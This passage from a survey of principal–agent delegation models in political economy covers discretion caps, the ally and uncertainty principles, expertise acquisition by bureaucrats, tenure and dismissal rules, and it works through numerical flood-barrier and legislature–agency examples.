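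Suppose the law sets the policy at 0. The agency would like to move it to X − ω, which would bring the outcome to exactly X. If d is small, the agency often cannot offset the shock, and the outcome lands far from what either side wants. If d is large, the agency can nearly always get X. The legislature's expected loss is lowest at

$$d=R-X.$$

With this limit, the agency gets its preferred outcome unless ω is below 2X − R. Below that point it would like to raise the policy by more than the law allows, so it goes to its limit. The outcome then lies somewhere between −X and X and averages 0. This happens with probability X/R, so the average outcome, or average drift, is

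$$X\left(1-\frac{X}{R}\right).$$

If R = 1 and X = 0.4, the agency may move policy by up to 0.6. When ω is 0.5, the agency lowers the policy by 0.1 and gets an outcome of 0.4. When ω is −0.7, it would like to raise the policy by 1.1 but can raise it by only 0.6, so the outcome is −0.1. The agency gets the outcome it prefers 60% of the time, and average drift is 0.24. The legislature's expected loss is about 0.117, compared with 0.333 if it gives the agency no discretion.

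This is Holmström's problem in different units. The legislature's ideal policy, −ω, is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length 2R, and the agency always wants a policy higher by X. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 halves the agency's bias from 0.4 to 0.2. The permitted policies, from −0.6 to 0.6, become 0.2 to 0.8, the same heights that an official with a bias of 0.2 uses under the best cap. Because losses are squared, halving the scale divides the loss of 0.117 by 4, which gives the same 0.029.

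Drift is a poor measure of how far an agency's aims are from the legislature's. When R is 1, an agency with an X of 0.1 and one with an X of 0.9 both produce an average drift of 0.09, because the first has wide discretion but little bias and the second is heavily biased but has almost no discretion. Average drift is greatest at an X of 0.5, where both discretion and bias are substantial. Under the formula, the agency has no discretion once X reaches R.

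### The ally principle and the uncertainty principle

Political scientists use the name "ally principle" for two different claims, and both hold in this game. In the selection version, a principal who can choose her agent should choose the one whose aims are closest to hers. The legislature's loss under the best limit is X² − 2X³/(3R), which rises with X until discretion disappears, so the legislature does better with a closer agency. In the discretion version, a principal should give a closer agent more freedom. Since d = R − X, discretion falls by one unit for each unit the agency moves away from the legislature, until none is left.

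The selection version is about whom to appoint, while the discretion version is about how much freedom to give an agent who already holds the post. A legislature that cannot choose who runs an agency can still decide how much discretion the law allows. The discretion version can also fail where the selection version holds. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, describes a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty of agencies that carry out policy badly. In that model, the legislature gives more discretion to an agency whose preferences are further from its own, but would still choose the closer agency if it could.

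The uncertainty principle comes from the same formula. If R doubles from 1 to 2 while X stays at 0.4, the permitted movement rises from 0.6 to 1.6. The legislature's loss from delegating rises from about 0.117 to 0.139, because the agency gets its preferred policy more often. But the loss from fixing the policy rises much more, from 0.333 to 1.333. Laussel and Long (2019) found the same pattern in a constitution that limits an elected politician with both a cap and a floor. The gap between the two should be wider when the state is more uncertain.

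Both principles depend on the details of the model. Holmström showed that greater uncertainty widens discretion when losses are squared but may not do so otherwise. Anesi and Seidmann found that greater uncertainty makes delegation more valuable compared with deciding alone if it adds equally likely states at both ends of the range, but not for every distribution.

A version of the flood example shows how it can fail. Suppose the river needs a barrier of height 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds, and the official's bias is 0.35. The minister permits only those two heights. When the river needs 0.1, the official wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, so he builds the right barrier every time. Delegation saves the minister the 0.16 she would lose by guessing.

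Now suppose each need can vary by 0.1 up or down, so that the river needs 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. When it needs 0.2, the official wants 0.55 and would choose 0.9. To prevent this, the minister has to raise the two permitted heights to 0.15 and 0.95. Her loss from guessing rises to 0.17, and her loss from delegating rises from zero to 0.0125. Although she knows less than before, delegation reduces her loss by slightly less, 0.1575.

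### A principal who cannot put odds on the state

Holmström's cap sits at 1 − b because the minister knows how common each kind of river is, and so can work out the average river among those on which the official reaches the cap. A minister who doesn't know this might instead look for the arrangement with the smallest loss on the worst river. By that standard, the cap is no better than full delegation. The official still overbuilds by b on rivers where the cap doesn't bind, so the worst loss is b² either way. A proof by He and colleagues shows that no fixed list of permitted heights does better, as long as the bias is at most 1/2.

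She can do better by choosing the list at random. With a bias of 1/2, full delegation and a fixed height of 1/2 both have a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose instead that she makes a random draw before the official chooses. With probability 1/3 she orders a barrier of 1/4, and with probability 2/3 she lets him choose any height between 1/2 and 1. The official's choice does well on dangerous rivers, and the fixed barrier offsets some of his losses on the safer ones. The expected loss is at most 0.1875 on every river.

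The best lottery is more elaborate than a random cap. He and colleagues show that it always permits one low default height,

$$a_0=b\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\,1-1/b}\right),$$

and always forbids the heights between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Above this gap there may be a range in which the official chooses freely, with a floor and a ceiling that the minister draws at random. With a bias of 1/2, the default is about 0.41 and the gap runs up to about 0.59. On the tamest river the official wants exactly 0.5. If she permitted 0.45, he would take it, and the default would no longer hold him back. With the gap in place, he leaves the default only when the river is dangerous enough to make a much taller barrier attractive.

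The worst-case loss under this rule is a₀², or about 0.166 at a bias of 1/2, a third less than without the lottery. At a bias of 0.2, the loss only falls from 0.0400 to 0.0393, so the lottery hardly seems worthwhile. He and colleagues compare the rule to capital budgeting in firms. A manager can keep a routine budget or propose a major expansion above an announced minimum size, and if headquarters approves, the manager chooses the scale within a range. In their version, however, approval depends on a lottery. A minister who disliked the result would be tempted to draw again, so she needs even more commitment than for an ordinary cap.

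The gap also depends on how much the principal knows. In work by Hu and Li and by Jia, cited by He and colleagues, the principal knows the average state but not the rest of the distribution, and the best rule is again an unbroken range, sometimes with random limits. The rule stays optimal even when the principal knows only the largest value the bias could take.

### Allies who know less

Lawyers as well as political scientists have relied on the ally principle. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule 2012) calls it an axiom of institutional design but points to many cases in history and institutional practice where it fails. Theorists have found several reasons why it might fail.

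The simplest reason not to choose the official whose aims are closest to the minister's is that candidates differ in more than their aims. Suppose one official has a bias of 0.05 but learns the right height only half the time, and otherwise knows no more than the minister. A second has a bias of 0.2 and always knows the right height. With full discretion, the first official gives her a loss of about 0.044. Most of that loss comes from the rivers he doesn't understand, and no cap can remove that part. The second official gives her a loss of 0.040 with full discretion and 0.029 with a cap, so she should choose him, although his bias is four times as large. Jo reports that Bendor and Meirowitz found that the ally principle holds among fully informed agents, but not when agents differ in capacity or are not fully informed.

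Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, also examined which assumptions the standard results rest on, and found that surprisingly few of the results need the principal to dislike risk. In the flood example, the minister would still delegate to an official with a bias b below 1/4 if her loss were the size of the error, with no extra weight on large errors. She would lose 1/4 on average by guessing and b by delegating.

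Many more of the results depend on assuming that uncertainty is the same for every policy. In Epstein and O'Halloran's game, a single number, ω, shifts the outcome of every policy equally. An agency that knows ω can therefore produce any outcome it likes, and the legislature has to worry only about which outcome the agency wants. If an untried policy carried more uncertainty than a familiar one, an expert in the familiar policy would have less of an advantage with other policies, and how well the agency did would no longer depend only on how closely its aims matched the legislature's.

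### When there are only a few possible states

Holmström assumed that the right height could be anywhere in a continuous range. Anesi and Seidmann kept his other assumptions but allowed only a finite number of equally likely values, and found that the discretion version of the ally principle no longer held.

Suppose the river needs a barrier of height 0, 1/2 or 1. If the official's bias is at most 0.25, the minister can permit only those three heights and get the right barrier every time. When the river needs 0, he wants at most 0.25, which is no closer to 1/2 than to 0. With a bias of 0.3, he would choose 1/2 when the river needs 0, so she has to make the next barrier up less attractive by making it taller. Her best list is then roughly 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. With a bias of 0.4, it is 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1.

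So a more biased official gets the same number of options, but all of them are higher, and the tallest is higher than the minister would want on any river. She drops an option only when the bias passes 1/2. At a bias of 0.6, for example, her best list is 0.3 and 0.9. Something like the discretion version therefore holds across large differences in bias, because the more biased official has fewer options and they lie closer together. In the later version of their paper, Anesi and Seidmann add that a larger bias can even make the decisions vary more.

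The selection version still holds in this model. If the minister gave the list of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1 to an official with a bias of 0.3, the official would clearly prefer the barrier intended for each river, and the minister could safely lower the heights a little. As the number of possible states grows, the best list approaches Holmström's range, so the exception matters most for decisions like a jury's, where the evidence can support only a few conclusions.

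The model also implies that a principal choosing between two equally biased candidates should sometimes pick the less expert one. Suppose the river needs 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the bias is 0.4. The best list for an official who can tell all four apart is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.87, which gives the minister a loss of about 0.042. If the official cannot distinguish the two tamest rivers, she can offer him about 0.27 and 0.87. He will choose the lower barrier on both tame rivers, and her loss falls to about 0.033. Given the same list, the full expert would choose the taller barrier on a river that needs 1/3. Anesi and Seidmann show that, for every intermediate bias, some less expert official is better for the principal than the full expert when there are at least four states. They show the same for Holmström's continuous model whenever delegation is worthwhile. It matters which rivers the official cannot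 distinguish, because one who couldn't tell tame rivers from dangerous ones would be no use to the minister.

### Agencies with a boss and a staff

Legislatures delegate to organisations, in which a politically appointed head may disagree with career staff. Jo models an agency in which a subordinate makes the first decision and a boss can change it, but changing it takes a fixed amount of time and effort. The boss will therefore tolerate a policy slightly different from the one the boss prefers. The subordinate knows this and moves the policy as far towards his own preference as the boss will accept.

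Suppose the legislature wants a policy of 0, the staff want −0.5, and the boss will overrule the staff only if their policy is more than 0.3 away from what he wants. If the boss also wants 0, the staff will choose −0.3, the edge of what he will tolerate. If he wants 0.3, they will choose 0, which is what the legislature wants. The legislature should therefore choose a boss who is biased in the opposite direction from the staff. Jo calls this the overshooting effect.

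When the legislature's preferred policy lies between the boss's and the staff's, the legislature also has no reason to make overruling easier. If the boss who wants 0.3 could overrule the staff with no difficulty, the policy would move from 0 to 0.3. Jo suggests this helps explain why it is hard to agree on reforms that strengthen an agency head's control.

The strategy depends on how the boss controls the staff. In one of Jo's extensions, the boss sees the staff's decision only some of the time. If he and the staff are too far apart, the staff stop compromising and do what they want, hoping he won't notice. With the numbers above, and losses equal to the size of the error, the boss who wants 0.3 would need to see the decision at least 62.5% of the time to keep the staff in line. If every available boss is too far from the staff to keep them in line, the legislature should go back to choosing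 the closest people it can find.

In another extension, the agency head finds it harder to overrule his staff the further he moves the policy from their proposal. The staff therefore exaggerate their proposal so that his partial correction brings the policy exactly where they want it. His views don't affect the outcome, and the legislature should care only about how close the staff's views are to its own, so a closer match between the legislature and the agency head need not lead to more delegation.

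### Limits that the agent can break

In Holmström's model, the official never builds above the cap. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (2002) considers a bureaucrat who can overstep the limits at some loss to himself. Gailmard found that legislators prefer overstepping to be easier and bureaucrats prefer it to be harder, because legislators set the limits knowing how easily the bureaucrat can break them.

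The flood example gives a similar result if the official's penalty grows with the size of the breach. Suppose he loses 0.4 for each unit of height above the cap, perhaps through hostile hearings and missed promotions. When he exceeds the cap, he builds 0.2 less than he wants, because the extra height isn't worth the penalty. If his bias is 0.2 and the minister sets the cap at zero, he exceeds it on every river and builds exactly the height she wants. He would much prefer a cap he could not exceed, because she would then set it at 0.8 and he could usually build the height he wants without any penalty.

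If both faced the same penalty, the minister would prefer this official to one with a bias of 0.05. The less biased official would build too low if she set the cap at zero, and even the best cap for him leaves her with a small loss. So the selection version of the ally principle fails here, because the penalty happens to cancel the larger bias. In Gailmard's own model, the legislature is still more willing to delegate to agencies whose preferences are close to its own. The legislature can also investigate an issue itself before delegating, and it investigates more when the agency is more distant, so it needs that agency's expertise less.

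The argument depends on who bears the penalty and what form it takes. If the official faced the same penalty for any breach, large or small, a minister using a cap would want that penalty to be heavy. If the penalty hurt her as much as him, the ordinary cap would be better. The "peril point" clauses in some renewals of the 1934 US trade act are an example. A commission named the lowest tariff that would not seriously harm domestic producers, and the President could go below it only by explaining the decision to Congress. Bagwell and Amador cite the historian Douglas Irwin's account of trade talks in 1961–62, in which American negotiators could not match a European offer of 20% cuts for fear of crossing those points. If the process burdens Congress too, Bagwell and Amador's model implies that the best limit is one the President never wants to cross.

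### Choosing someone different on purpose

In all these models, the outcome depends only on the state of the world and on what people inside the government do. If outsiders also react to who holds authority, the principal may want an agent whose aims differ from its own. Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument for a conservative central banker is the best-known example.

Suppose a government wants zero inflation and also wants output 2% above its normal level. Output rises above normal only to the extent that inflation is higher than people expected. If people expect no inflation, the government will be tempted to create some. People know this, so they set wages and prices with that inflation in mind. If the government puts equal weight on squared misses of its two targets, the temptation to push inflation above what people expect disappears only when they expect 2%. The government then gets 2% inflation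 and no extra output.

Promising lower inflation doesn't help, because the government would want to break the promise once wages are set. Instead, it can hand monetary policy to a banker who puts only a quarter as much weight on output. The same calculation then gives inflation of 0.5%, with output no lower than before. A banker with exactly the government's aims would face the same temptation and produce the same 2% inflation. The government gains from the difference in aims because wage-setters can see it, but it keeps that gain only if it cannot overrule the banker at will.

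The banker's aims can also differ too much from the government's. When an unexpected shock reduces output, a banker who shares the government's aims would offset half of it, the conservative banker would offset a fifth, and a banker who cared only about inflation would offset none. So the government should choose someone who is more averse to inflation than it is but still cares about output.

John Vickers made a related argument in 1985. Anesi and Seidmann describe it as a case where the agent's decision is part of a larger game in which other players respond to it. They also cite work by Steven Callander on another reason to appoint a more biased agent, which is that such an agent may work harder to become informed.

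## Formal models: discretion as payment for acquiring expertise

The official in the flood example and the agency in Epstein and O'Halloran's game both know their subject from the start. Real officials have to learn theirs, which can take years. If learning takes effort, the freedom a minister gives her official affects whether he learns anything, as well as what he does with his knowledge.

### When the boss can overrule

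Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision. A minister may have the right to choose a flood scheme but know nothing about the options. If she normally approves whatever her official recommends, the official has real authority.

In their model, the possible projects look identical until somebody studies them, and at least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick at random. The minister and the official each decide how hard to study. The minister learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the official does the same with probability e. If the minister has the right to decide and is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the official is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she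 approves it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing.

The official's work is therefore wasted whenever the minister has done hers. Let v be what his favourite project is worth to him, and k the fraction of v that he gets on average from her favourite. He studies until the cost of a little more effort equals

$$(1-E)\,v\ \text{ if she keeps the right to decide,}\qquad (1-kE)\,v\ \text{ if he has it.}$$

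Since k is normally less than 1, the agent works harder when the principal cannot overrule him. She also studies less, because her knowledge then matters only when he has learned nothing.

For example, let each person's favourite be worth 1 to that person and an average of 0.5 to the other, and let the effort of studying reduce the minister's payoff by E² and the official's by 0.625e². If the minister keeps the right to decide, she learns 37.5% of the time and the official learns 50%. If she hands it over, she learns 12.5% of the time and he learns 75%. Her expected gain after subtracting her own effort is 0.39 in both cases. If his favourite were worth 0.6 to her, she would do better by delegating, with a gain of 0.47 instead of 0.43. If it were worth only 0.4, she would do better by keeping the decision. The discretion version of the ally principle holds here, and part of the benefit of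 delegating is that the official learns more.

A minister can gain from being too busy to check a subordinate's work. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates may show more initiative when their boss is overloaded, when a deadline is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before overruling them, although formal authority stays at the top. They contrast this with checks for fraud or tax evasion, where more checking improves behaviour because both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct. When the task is to choose a project, nobody knows which is best until somebody has done the work, and a boss who finds out for herself makes her subordinate's work useless.

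### Knowledge that is worth little elsewhere

Other employers may pay little for knowledge of one agency's accounting system, procedures and policy details. Economists call acquiring such knowledge a *relationship-specific* investment. It creates a *hold-up problem*, because once one side has invested, the other can take away the return. A person who expects this may not invest at all.

An early draft of *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2004) describes two ways an official can lose the return on his expertise. Politicians can dismiss him, or keep him and make him use his knowledge for policies he dislikes. In business, the usual remedy is to let the person who invests own the asset, but an official cannot own a policy area. Gailmard and Patty argue that secure tenure protects him against dismissal and that discretion gives him something to gain by staying.

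### Two periods, two kinds of official

In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Gailmard and Patty model a legislature and a bureaucrat who interact over two periods. The bureaucrat is either a *zealot*, who cares about policy outcomes as well as money, or a *slacker*, who cares only about money. The bureaucrat knows his own type, but the legislature knows only that a share ζ (zeta) of possible recruits are zealots.

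The legislature first sets a window, D₁, and the bureaucrat can choose any policy between −D₁ and D₁. He then decides whether to become an expert at a cost of c. An expert sees the state, ω, before choosing a policy, while a non-expert has to guess. As in Epstein and O'Halloran's game, the outcome is the policy plus ω, and the legislature wants an outcome of 0. A zealot's preferred outcome is positive, and its size measures his bias. Losses equal the distance between the actual and preferred outcomes, rather than the square of that distance.

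After the first period, the bureaucrat can leave for an outside job that pays w, which is more than the government wage, r. If he asks to stay, he keeps his post with probability ρ, which measures the security of tenure. The legislature then sets a new window, D₂, knowing whether he has become an expert. If he leaves or loses his post, the legislature hires a recruit and gives him the starting window. A zealot who has left still cares about the policy his successor makes.

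A slacker never acquires expertise, because it costs him c and doesn't raise his pay in either job. He leaves after the first period because w is higher than r.

A zealot has to compare what he pays now with what he can do later. Write V₁(D) for his expected policy payoff when an expert with his aims chooses within a window D, and V₀(D) for his payoff when a non-expert does. He becomes an expert if c is no more than

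$$V_1(D_1)-V_0(D_1)+\rho\Big[V_1(D_2)-\big(\zeta V_1(D_1)+(1-\zeta)V_0(D_1)\big)-(w-r)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the agent's benefit from expertise in the first period. The square bracket is his net gain from staying for the second, when he makes policy himself instead of leaving it to a random replacement but gives up the higher outside wage. He can stay only with probability ρ, so this gain counts for less when his job is insecure.

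### A worked example

Let ω be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the zealot want an outcome of 0.1. Three in ten recruits are zealots (ζ = 0.3), and the outside job pays 0.05 more than the government.

By the formula from Epstein and O'Halloran's game, the best window for a known expert is 0.9. The legislature gives new recruits the same window, although most of them will be slackers who learn nothing. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an ignorant slacker makes the same choice as an ignorant zealot and sets the policy at 0.1. This choice raises the legislature's expected loss only from 0.500 to 0.505, while a zealot who learns reduces it to 0.095.

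An expert zealot gets exactly the outcome he wants nine times out of ten, and he misses it by 0.01 on average. Without expertise, he would miss it by 0.5 on average. Knowing the state is therefore worth 0.49 to him in each period he holds the post.

If he leaves after the first period, there is a 30% chance that another zealot takes over, learns the job and makes the policy he would have made. There is a 70% chance that a slacker takes over and guesses. By staying, he gains 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.343 on average and gives up 0.05 in pay, for a net gain of 0.293. The highest cost he will bear is therefore

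$$0.49+0.293\rho.$$

This is about 0.75 with secure tenure (ρ = 0.9) and about 0.58 with insecure tenure (ρ = 0.3). If expertise costs 0.65, zealots will acquire it only when tenure is secure.

The legislature wants zealots to learn. If nobody learns, it fixes the policy at 0 and loses 0.5 in each of the two periods, for a total of 1.00. If zealots learn and their tenure is secure, its total loss falls to about 0.69.

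Neither tenure nor discretion is enough by itself. If a zealot is certain to lose his post after one period, he will invest at most 0.49 in expertise. If the legislature fixes the policy at 0, he will invest nothing even with a job for life, because he can't act on what he learns. If it gives him a window of discretion at first but is sure to take it away later, he will plan to leave and again invest at most 0.49.

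Tenure is necessary in this sense only because using expertise for one period does not justify the effort of acquiring it. Gailmard and Patty assume this, and say that without the assumption zealots would acquire expertise even for a short job. Their argument therefore applies to expertise that must be used for years to be worth acquiring, and is not a reason to offer tenure to someone who can learn the job in a month.

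### Clerks or politicised experts

The model has two possible outcomes. In the first, which Gailmard and Patty call a regime of clerkship, the legislature gives no discretion, nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after one period. The bureaucrat carries out a fixed policy for a wage. Clerkship is the best the legislature can do when the state varies little, when zealots and the legislature want very different things, or when expertise is too hard to acquire.

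In the other outcome, politicised competence, zealots learn the job and try to stay, while slackers do neither. Everyone who stays for the second period is therefore an expert with an agenda. In the model, an agency that gives its longest-serving staff the most power is rewarding expertise, though an outsider might think it rewards seniority for its own sake.

Reformers who designed the American civil service wanted *neutral competence*, meaning experts who would analyse the options impartially and then carry out whatever elected politicians chose. In the model, an expert slacker would be ideal, because he has no agenda and would be willing to use his knowledge to produce an outcome of exactly 0 every time. But slackers gain nothing from expertise, so they never acquire it. Raising the government wage above the outside wage would persuade them to stay, but they still wouldn't learn. The lower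 government wage helps to separate them from the zealots, although a large enough gap would drive expert zealots away too. In the worked example, where expertise costs 0.65 and ρ is 0.9, a gap of more than about 0.165 would stop zealots from learning.

The legislature therefore partly chooses its problem of controlling experts. It gives power to people with strong views because only they will learn enough to use it well. The ally principle still applies among these zealots, since one with exactly the legislature's aims would be both expert and faithful. But Gailmard and Patty regard such complete agreement as exceptional.

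Bias also discourages learning, because it reduces the discretion that makes learning worthwhile. Suppose the zealot wants an outcome of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The legislature gives a known expert a window of 0.5 but a new recruit only 0.15, because an ignorant recruit would use a wider window to push policy in the wrong direction. With secure tenure, this zealot will invest at most about 0.29 in becoming an expert, compared with 0.75 for the less biased one. He invests less because he expects to have less control over policy, though he cares about it just as much.

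### Is the discretion really a payment?

In this model, the legislature never gives an expert more discretion than it would give someone who already knew the state. The window of 0.9 is the best one for using the expert's knowledge. Discretion motivates the zealot because it lets him move policy towards what he wants, but the legislature gives up nothing extra to reward him.

The reward is credible because taking away a zealot's discretion after he has acquired expertise would raise the legislature's own loss from 0.095 to 0.5. He can therefore rely on having a wide window later, even if the legislature promises nothing.

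Gailmard and Patty also say that the legislature could not do better even by committing to future windows in advance. The worked example suggests that this isn't always true. Suppose a zealot wants an outcome of 0.3, has secure tenure, and can acquire expertise at a cost of 0.65. The best window for using his knowledge is 0.7, but with that window he will accept a cost of only about 0.62, so he doesn't learn and the legislature loses 1.00 over the two periods. If the legislature could promise a window of 0.8 in both periods, he would accept a cost of up to about 0.67, so he would learn and the legislature's loss would fall to about 0.86. The extra 0.1 of discretion is a payment for learning, because the legislature would prefer to take it back once he had learned.

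Even the smaller window depends on the same kind of commitment as Dessein's theorem. Gailmard and Patty let the legislature change the window between periods but not overrule a decision that falls within it. If the legislature could overrule such decisions, expertise might be useless to the zealot.

### What the result depends on

Gailmard and Patty assume that the legislature pays no bonuses for becoming an expert. If it could verify expertise and pay for it, even slackers would learn, and neutral competence would be possible. They defend the assumption by noting that such payments have been rare and small in the US civil service. They also argue that discretion has an advantage when nobody can observe expertise. A bonus for learning is then useless, but the legislature can infer from a bureaucrat's decision to stay for less money that he is an expert zealot, and will willingly give him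 discretion.

The legislature also cannot reward or punish the bureaucrat for first-period outcomes. This is a strong restriction in the worked example, where an expert zealot's outcome is exactly 0.1 nine times in ten, so anyone who saw a few results would know that he had acquired expertise. In practice, outcomes are harder to interpret, and a bad one may take years to appear. Gailmard and Patty leave punishment for outcomes to later work.

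In the model, zealots learn less when there are more of them, and the effect is large in the worked example. A zealot who expects another zealot to replace him can take the higher outside wage and still get the policy he wants, so expert administration becomes a public good that each would like somebody else to provide.

| Share of zealots (ζ) | Highest cost with insecure tenure (ρ = 0.3) | Highest cost with secure tenure (ρ = 0.9) |
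|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the cost of acquiring expertise is 0.65, secure tenure no longer leads zealots to learn once they make up more than about 53% of recruits. When they make up 90%, tenure makes no difference because a zealot would rather leave anyway.

But this free-riding depends on the assumption that a zealot hired in the second period will learn if first-period zealots do. At a learning cost of 0.65, he would not, because only one period remains. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge this difficulty and justify the assumption as a stand-in for a longer game in which every new recruit has a future. If replacements never learned, a zealot would learn at a cost of up to about 0.89 with secure tenure and 0.62 without it, regardless of how many other zealots there were. The case for tenure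 would still hold, since 0.65 falls between those figures, but the free-riding result would not. That result also seems weaker because it requires the departing zealot to believe that his successor wants the same things he does, while real enthusiasts often disagree.

### Making ignorance uncomfortable

In the models discussed so far, agents learn more when they have more discretion. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) finds that a principal can sometimes get an agent to learn by removing options, even when the two agree completely about what to do.

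His example can be restated with flood barriers. The right height for a river barrier is 0, 2 or 4 metres, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The minister and the official each lose the square of the error in height. Without studying the river, the official would build 2 metres and lose 3 on average. If he studies it, he builds the right height and has no such loss, so he will study only if he counts the effort as a loss of less than 3.

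Now the minister forbids the 2-metre barrier. An ignorant official must choose 0 or 4, and he loses 7 on average. An informed one builds the right barrier unless the river needs 2 metres, in which case he is 2 metres off, and he loses 1 on average. The ban therefore raises the benefit of studying from 3 to 6. It wastes some of his knowledge, but if studying costs between 3 and 4, the two are better off overall, and the minister can compensate him for part of the cost. Above 4, the ban can still make him study, but his effort and the missing option together cost the two more than the information is worth to them.

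Compromises are most attractive to people who don't know the answer, so banning them hurts the ignorant more than the informed. Szalay suggests that this may help explain why judges must convict or acquit, even when they would like something in between. The principal must stick to the ban, because if the official could get an exception by reporting that the river needed 2 metres, he could ask for one without studying it.

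The result depends on how much large errors matter. If losses in the barrier example were equal to the error instead of its square, studying would be worth 1.5 with or without the middle option, so the ban would waste information and give no extra reason to learn. Gailmard and Patty use losses of this kind, which is one reason Szalay's argument doesn't carry over directly to their model. Szalay also finds that limits are useful only when the agent cares moderately about the decision. An agent who cares very little would need too strong an incentive to learn, and one who cares a lot will learn anyway.

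Gao (2019), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, reports joint work with Ian Ball that applies this idea to a biased agent. The best set of permitted decisions has a cap to limit the effect of the agent's bias, and it may also have a gap around the safe decisions that an ignorant agent would choose. They find that the principal does best with a somewhat biased agent, which contradicts the selection version of the ally principle.

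The original flood example shows why. With a bias of 0.1, an official who knows nothing about the river wants to build 0.6, while the minister, knowing equally little, would want 0.5. Suppose she forbids everything between 0.5 and slightly more than 0.7. An ignorant official now chooses 0.5, which adds 0.01 to his expected loss and takes 0.01 off hers. The gap adds less than a tenth as much to an informed official's expected loss. The minister has therefore punished ignorance without hurting herself. She could not do this if the official shared her aims exactly, because any decision that was worse for him would also be worse for her.

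### When other employers want the expertise

Gailmard and Patty's slackers never acquire expertise because it doesn't raise their pay. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, change this by adding promotions and separating agencies according to whether private employers value their staff's expertise. In their example from the US Treasury, running government bond auctions takes skills that few other employers need, while a bank examiner's skills are valuable to banks.

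When the skills have little value outside the agency, it can use promotion to separate slackers from zealots. In a numerical example from the paper, promotion to manager raises pay by about 0.07, but meeting the standard requires effort equivalent to 0.20 in pay. Slackers don't make the effort and remain clerks. Zealots become managers because they also expect about 0.13 worth of satisfaction from making policy, which is just enough to make the effort worthwhile.

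If the skills are valuable outside the agency, both slackers and zealots have a reason to learn them. The agency then sets managers' pay below what they could earn outside, but not so far below that zealots leave. Slackers qualify, get promoted and go to the private sector. The agency still ends up with expert zealots, but it has also trained people who leave before doing any useful policy work. Expertise among new managers is therefore poor evidence that they care about policy, and whether they stay is a better test.

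The same model qualifies Aghion and Tirole's finding about overruling. When the political head and the manager usually agree, the head accepts proposals unless her review reveals a problem. More review then means more rejections, and the manager works less. When they usually disagree, she rejects proposals unless her review shows that they are good for her. Without review, the manager then has no chance of approval, so more review makes him work harder. Suppose a good project helps the head as much as a bad one harms her. If 80% of the manager's favoured projects are good for her, raising the chance of an informative review from zero to one half cuts his effort by 10%. If only 30% are good for her, the same change raises his effort from zero to a positive amount.

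Disagreement still reduces expertise overall. As the two sides' interests diverge, the head invests more in her own ability to review projects and lowers the standard for promotion, because a skilled manager's work is worth less to her. Cameron and colleagues use this result to explain why political control and competence tend to trade off.

### Policy made at the centre

A president who writes policy in the White House takes away the discretion that Gailmard and Patty's zealots work for, even if every official keeps his job. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models the consequences. A president and a bureaucrat each work on a policy proposal, and the harder they work, the more likely they are to produce one that can be carried out. The president chooses between the proposals and the existing policy. The bureaucrat then carries out the decision or resigns, and an election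 takes place before the model's second period.

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the president's own efforts discourage the bureaucrat, whose proposal matters less when the president has one too. Here, though, a zealot may also quit because he can't bear to carry out a policy he opposes, even though resigning doesn't change the policy. In Gailmard and Patty's model, by contrast, a bad policy hurts a zealot just as much after he has left.

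Those who quit are mostly moderates. An extreme zealot on the opposite side from the president may tolerate the current policy because he would gain a lot from shaping policy under the next president. A very moderate zealot on the president's side may stay in the hope of making later policy less extreme. Many of those in between expect to gain too little from staying. If presidents of opposing parties keep imposing their policies, agencies can end up with slackers and extreme zealots on one side or the other. Presidents still have reason to make policy centrally, because they benefit immediately while the damage to the agencies builds up over time.

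This outcome is worse for a legislature than Gailmard and Patty's politicised competence. The experts who remain are the most biased, and the discretion version of the ally principle implies that the legislature should give them the least discretion. Legal protection against dismissal won't keep the moderates, because dismissal isn't why they leave.

### Dismissal for political reasons

In the models so far, tenure security is a number, ρ, and nobody decides whom to dismiss. Prompted by efforts to remove job protections from many US federal officials, Alexander and Holloway (2026) let an administration make that decision in *Fire At Will*. They compare at-will employment, under which the administration can dismiss anyone, with just-cause employment, under which it needs hard evidence of shirking.

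The officials in this model don't care about policy and can't acquire expertise. They differ in ability and party, and they work only to keep their jobs. The administration cares enough about party that it would replace every opponent if it could. Under at-will employment, an official from the opposing party never works, because he will lose his job whether his project succeeds or fails. A supporter has a reason to work, since the administration will keep him if his project succeeds.

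With just-cause protection, the administration has to monitor an opponent to dismiss him, and he can protect himself by working. Suppose monitoring catches a shirker two times in three, the burden of working equals 0.2 of the value an official places on keeping his job, and a supporter in the post is worth an eighth as much to the administration as a successful project. If the burden of monitoring equals 0.025 of the value of a successful project, the administration monitors 30% of the time and the opponent works 70% of the time. The opponent works because the administration wants to get rid of him and so sometimes monitors him. He would have no reason to work if it never did, and monitoring would be pointless if he always worked.

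Job protection has a drawback when officials support the administration, because those who turn out to be bad at the job are harder to replace. Alexander and Holloway find that just-cause rules become more attractive relative to at-will rules as an administration inherits more opponents and fewer supporters. They suggest that protection would be more useful at the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president than at an agency whose staff mostly agree with the White House.

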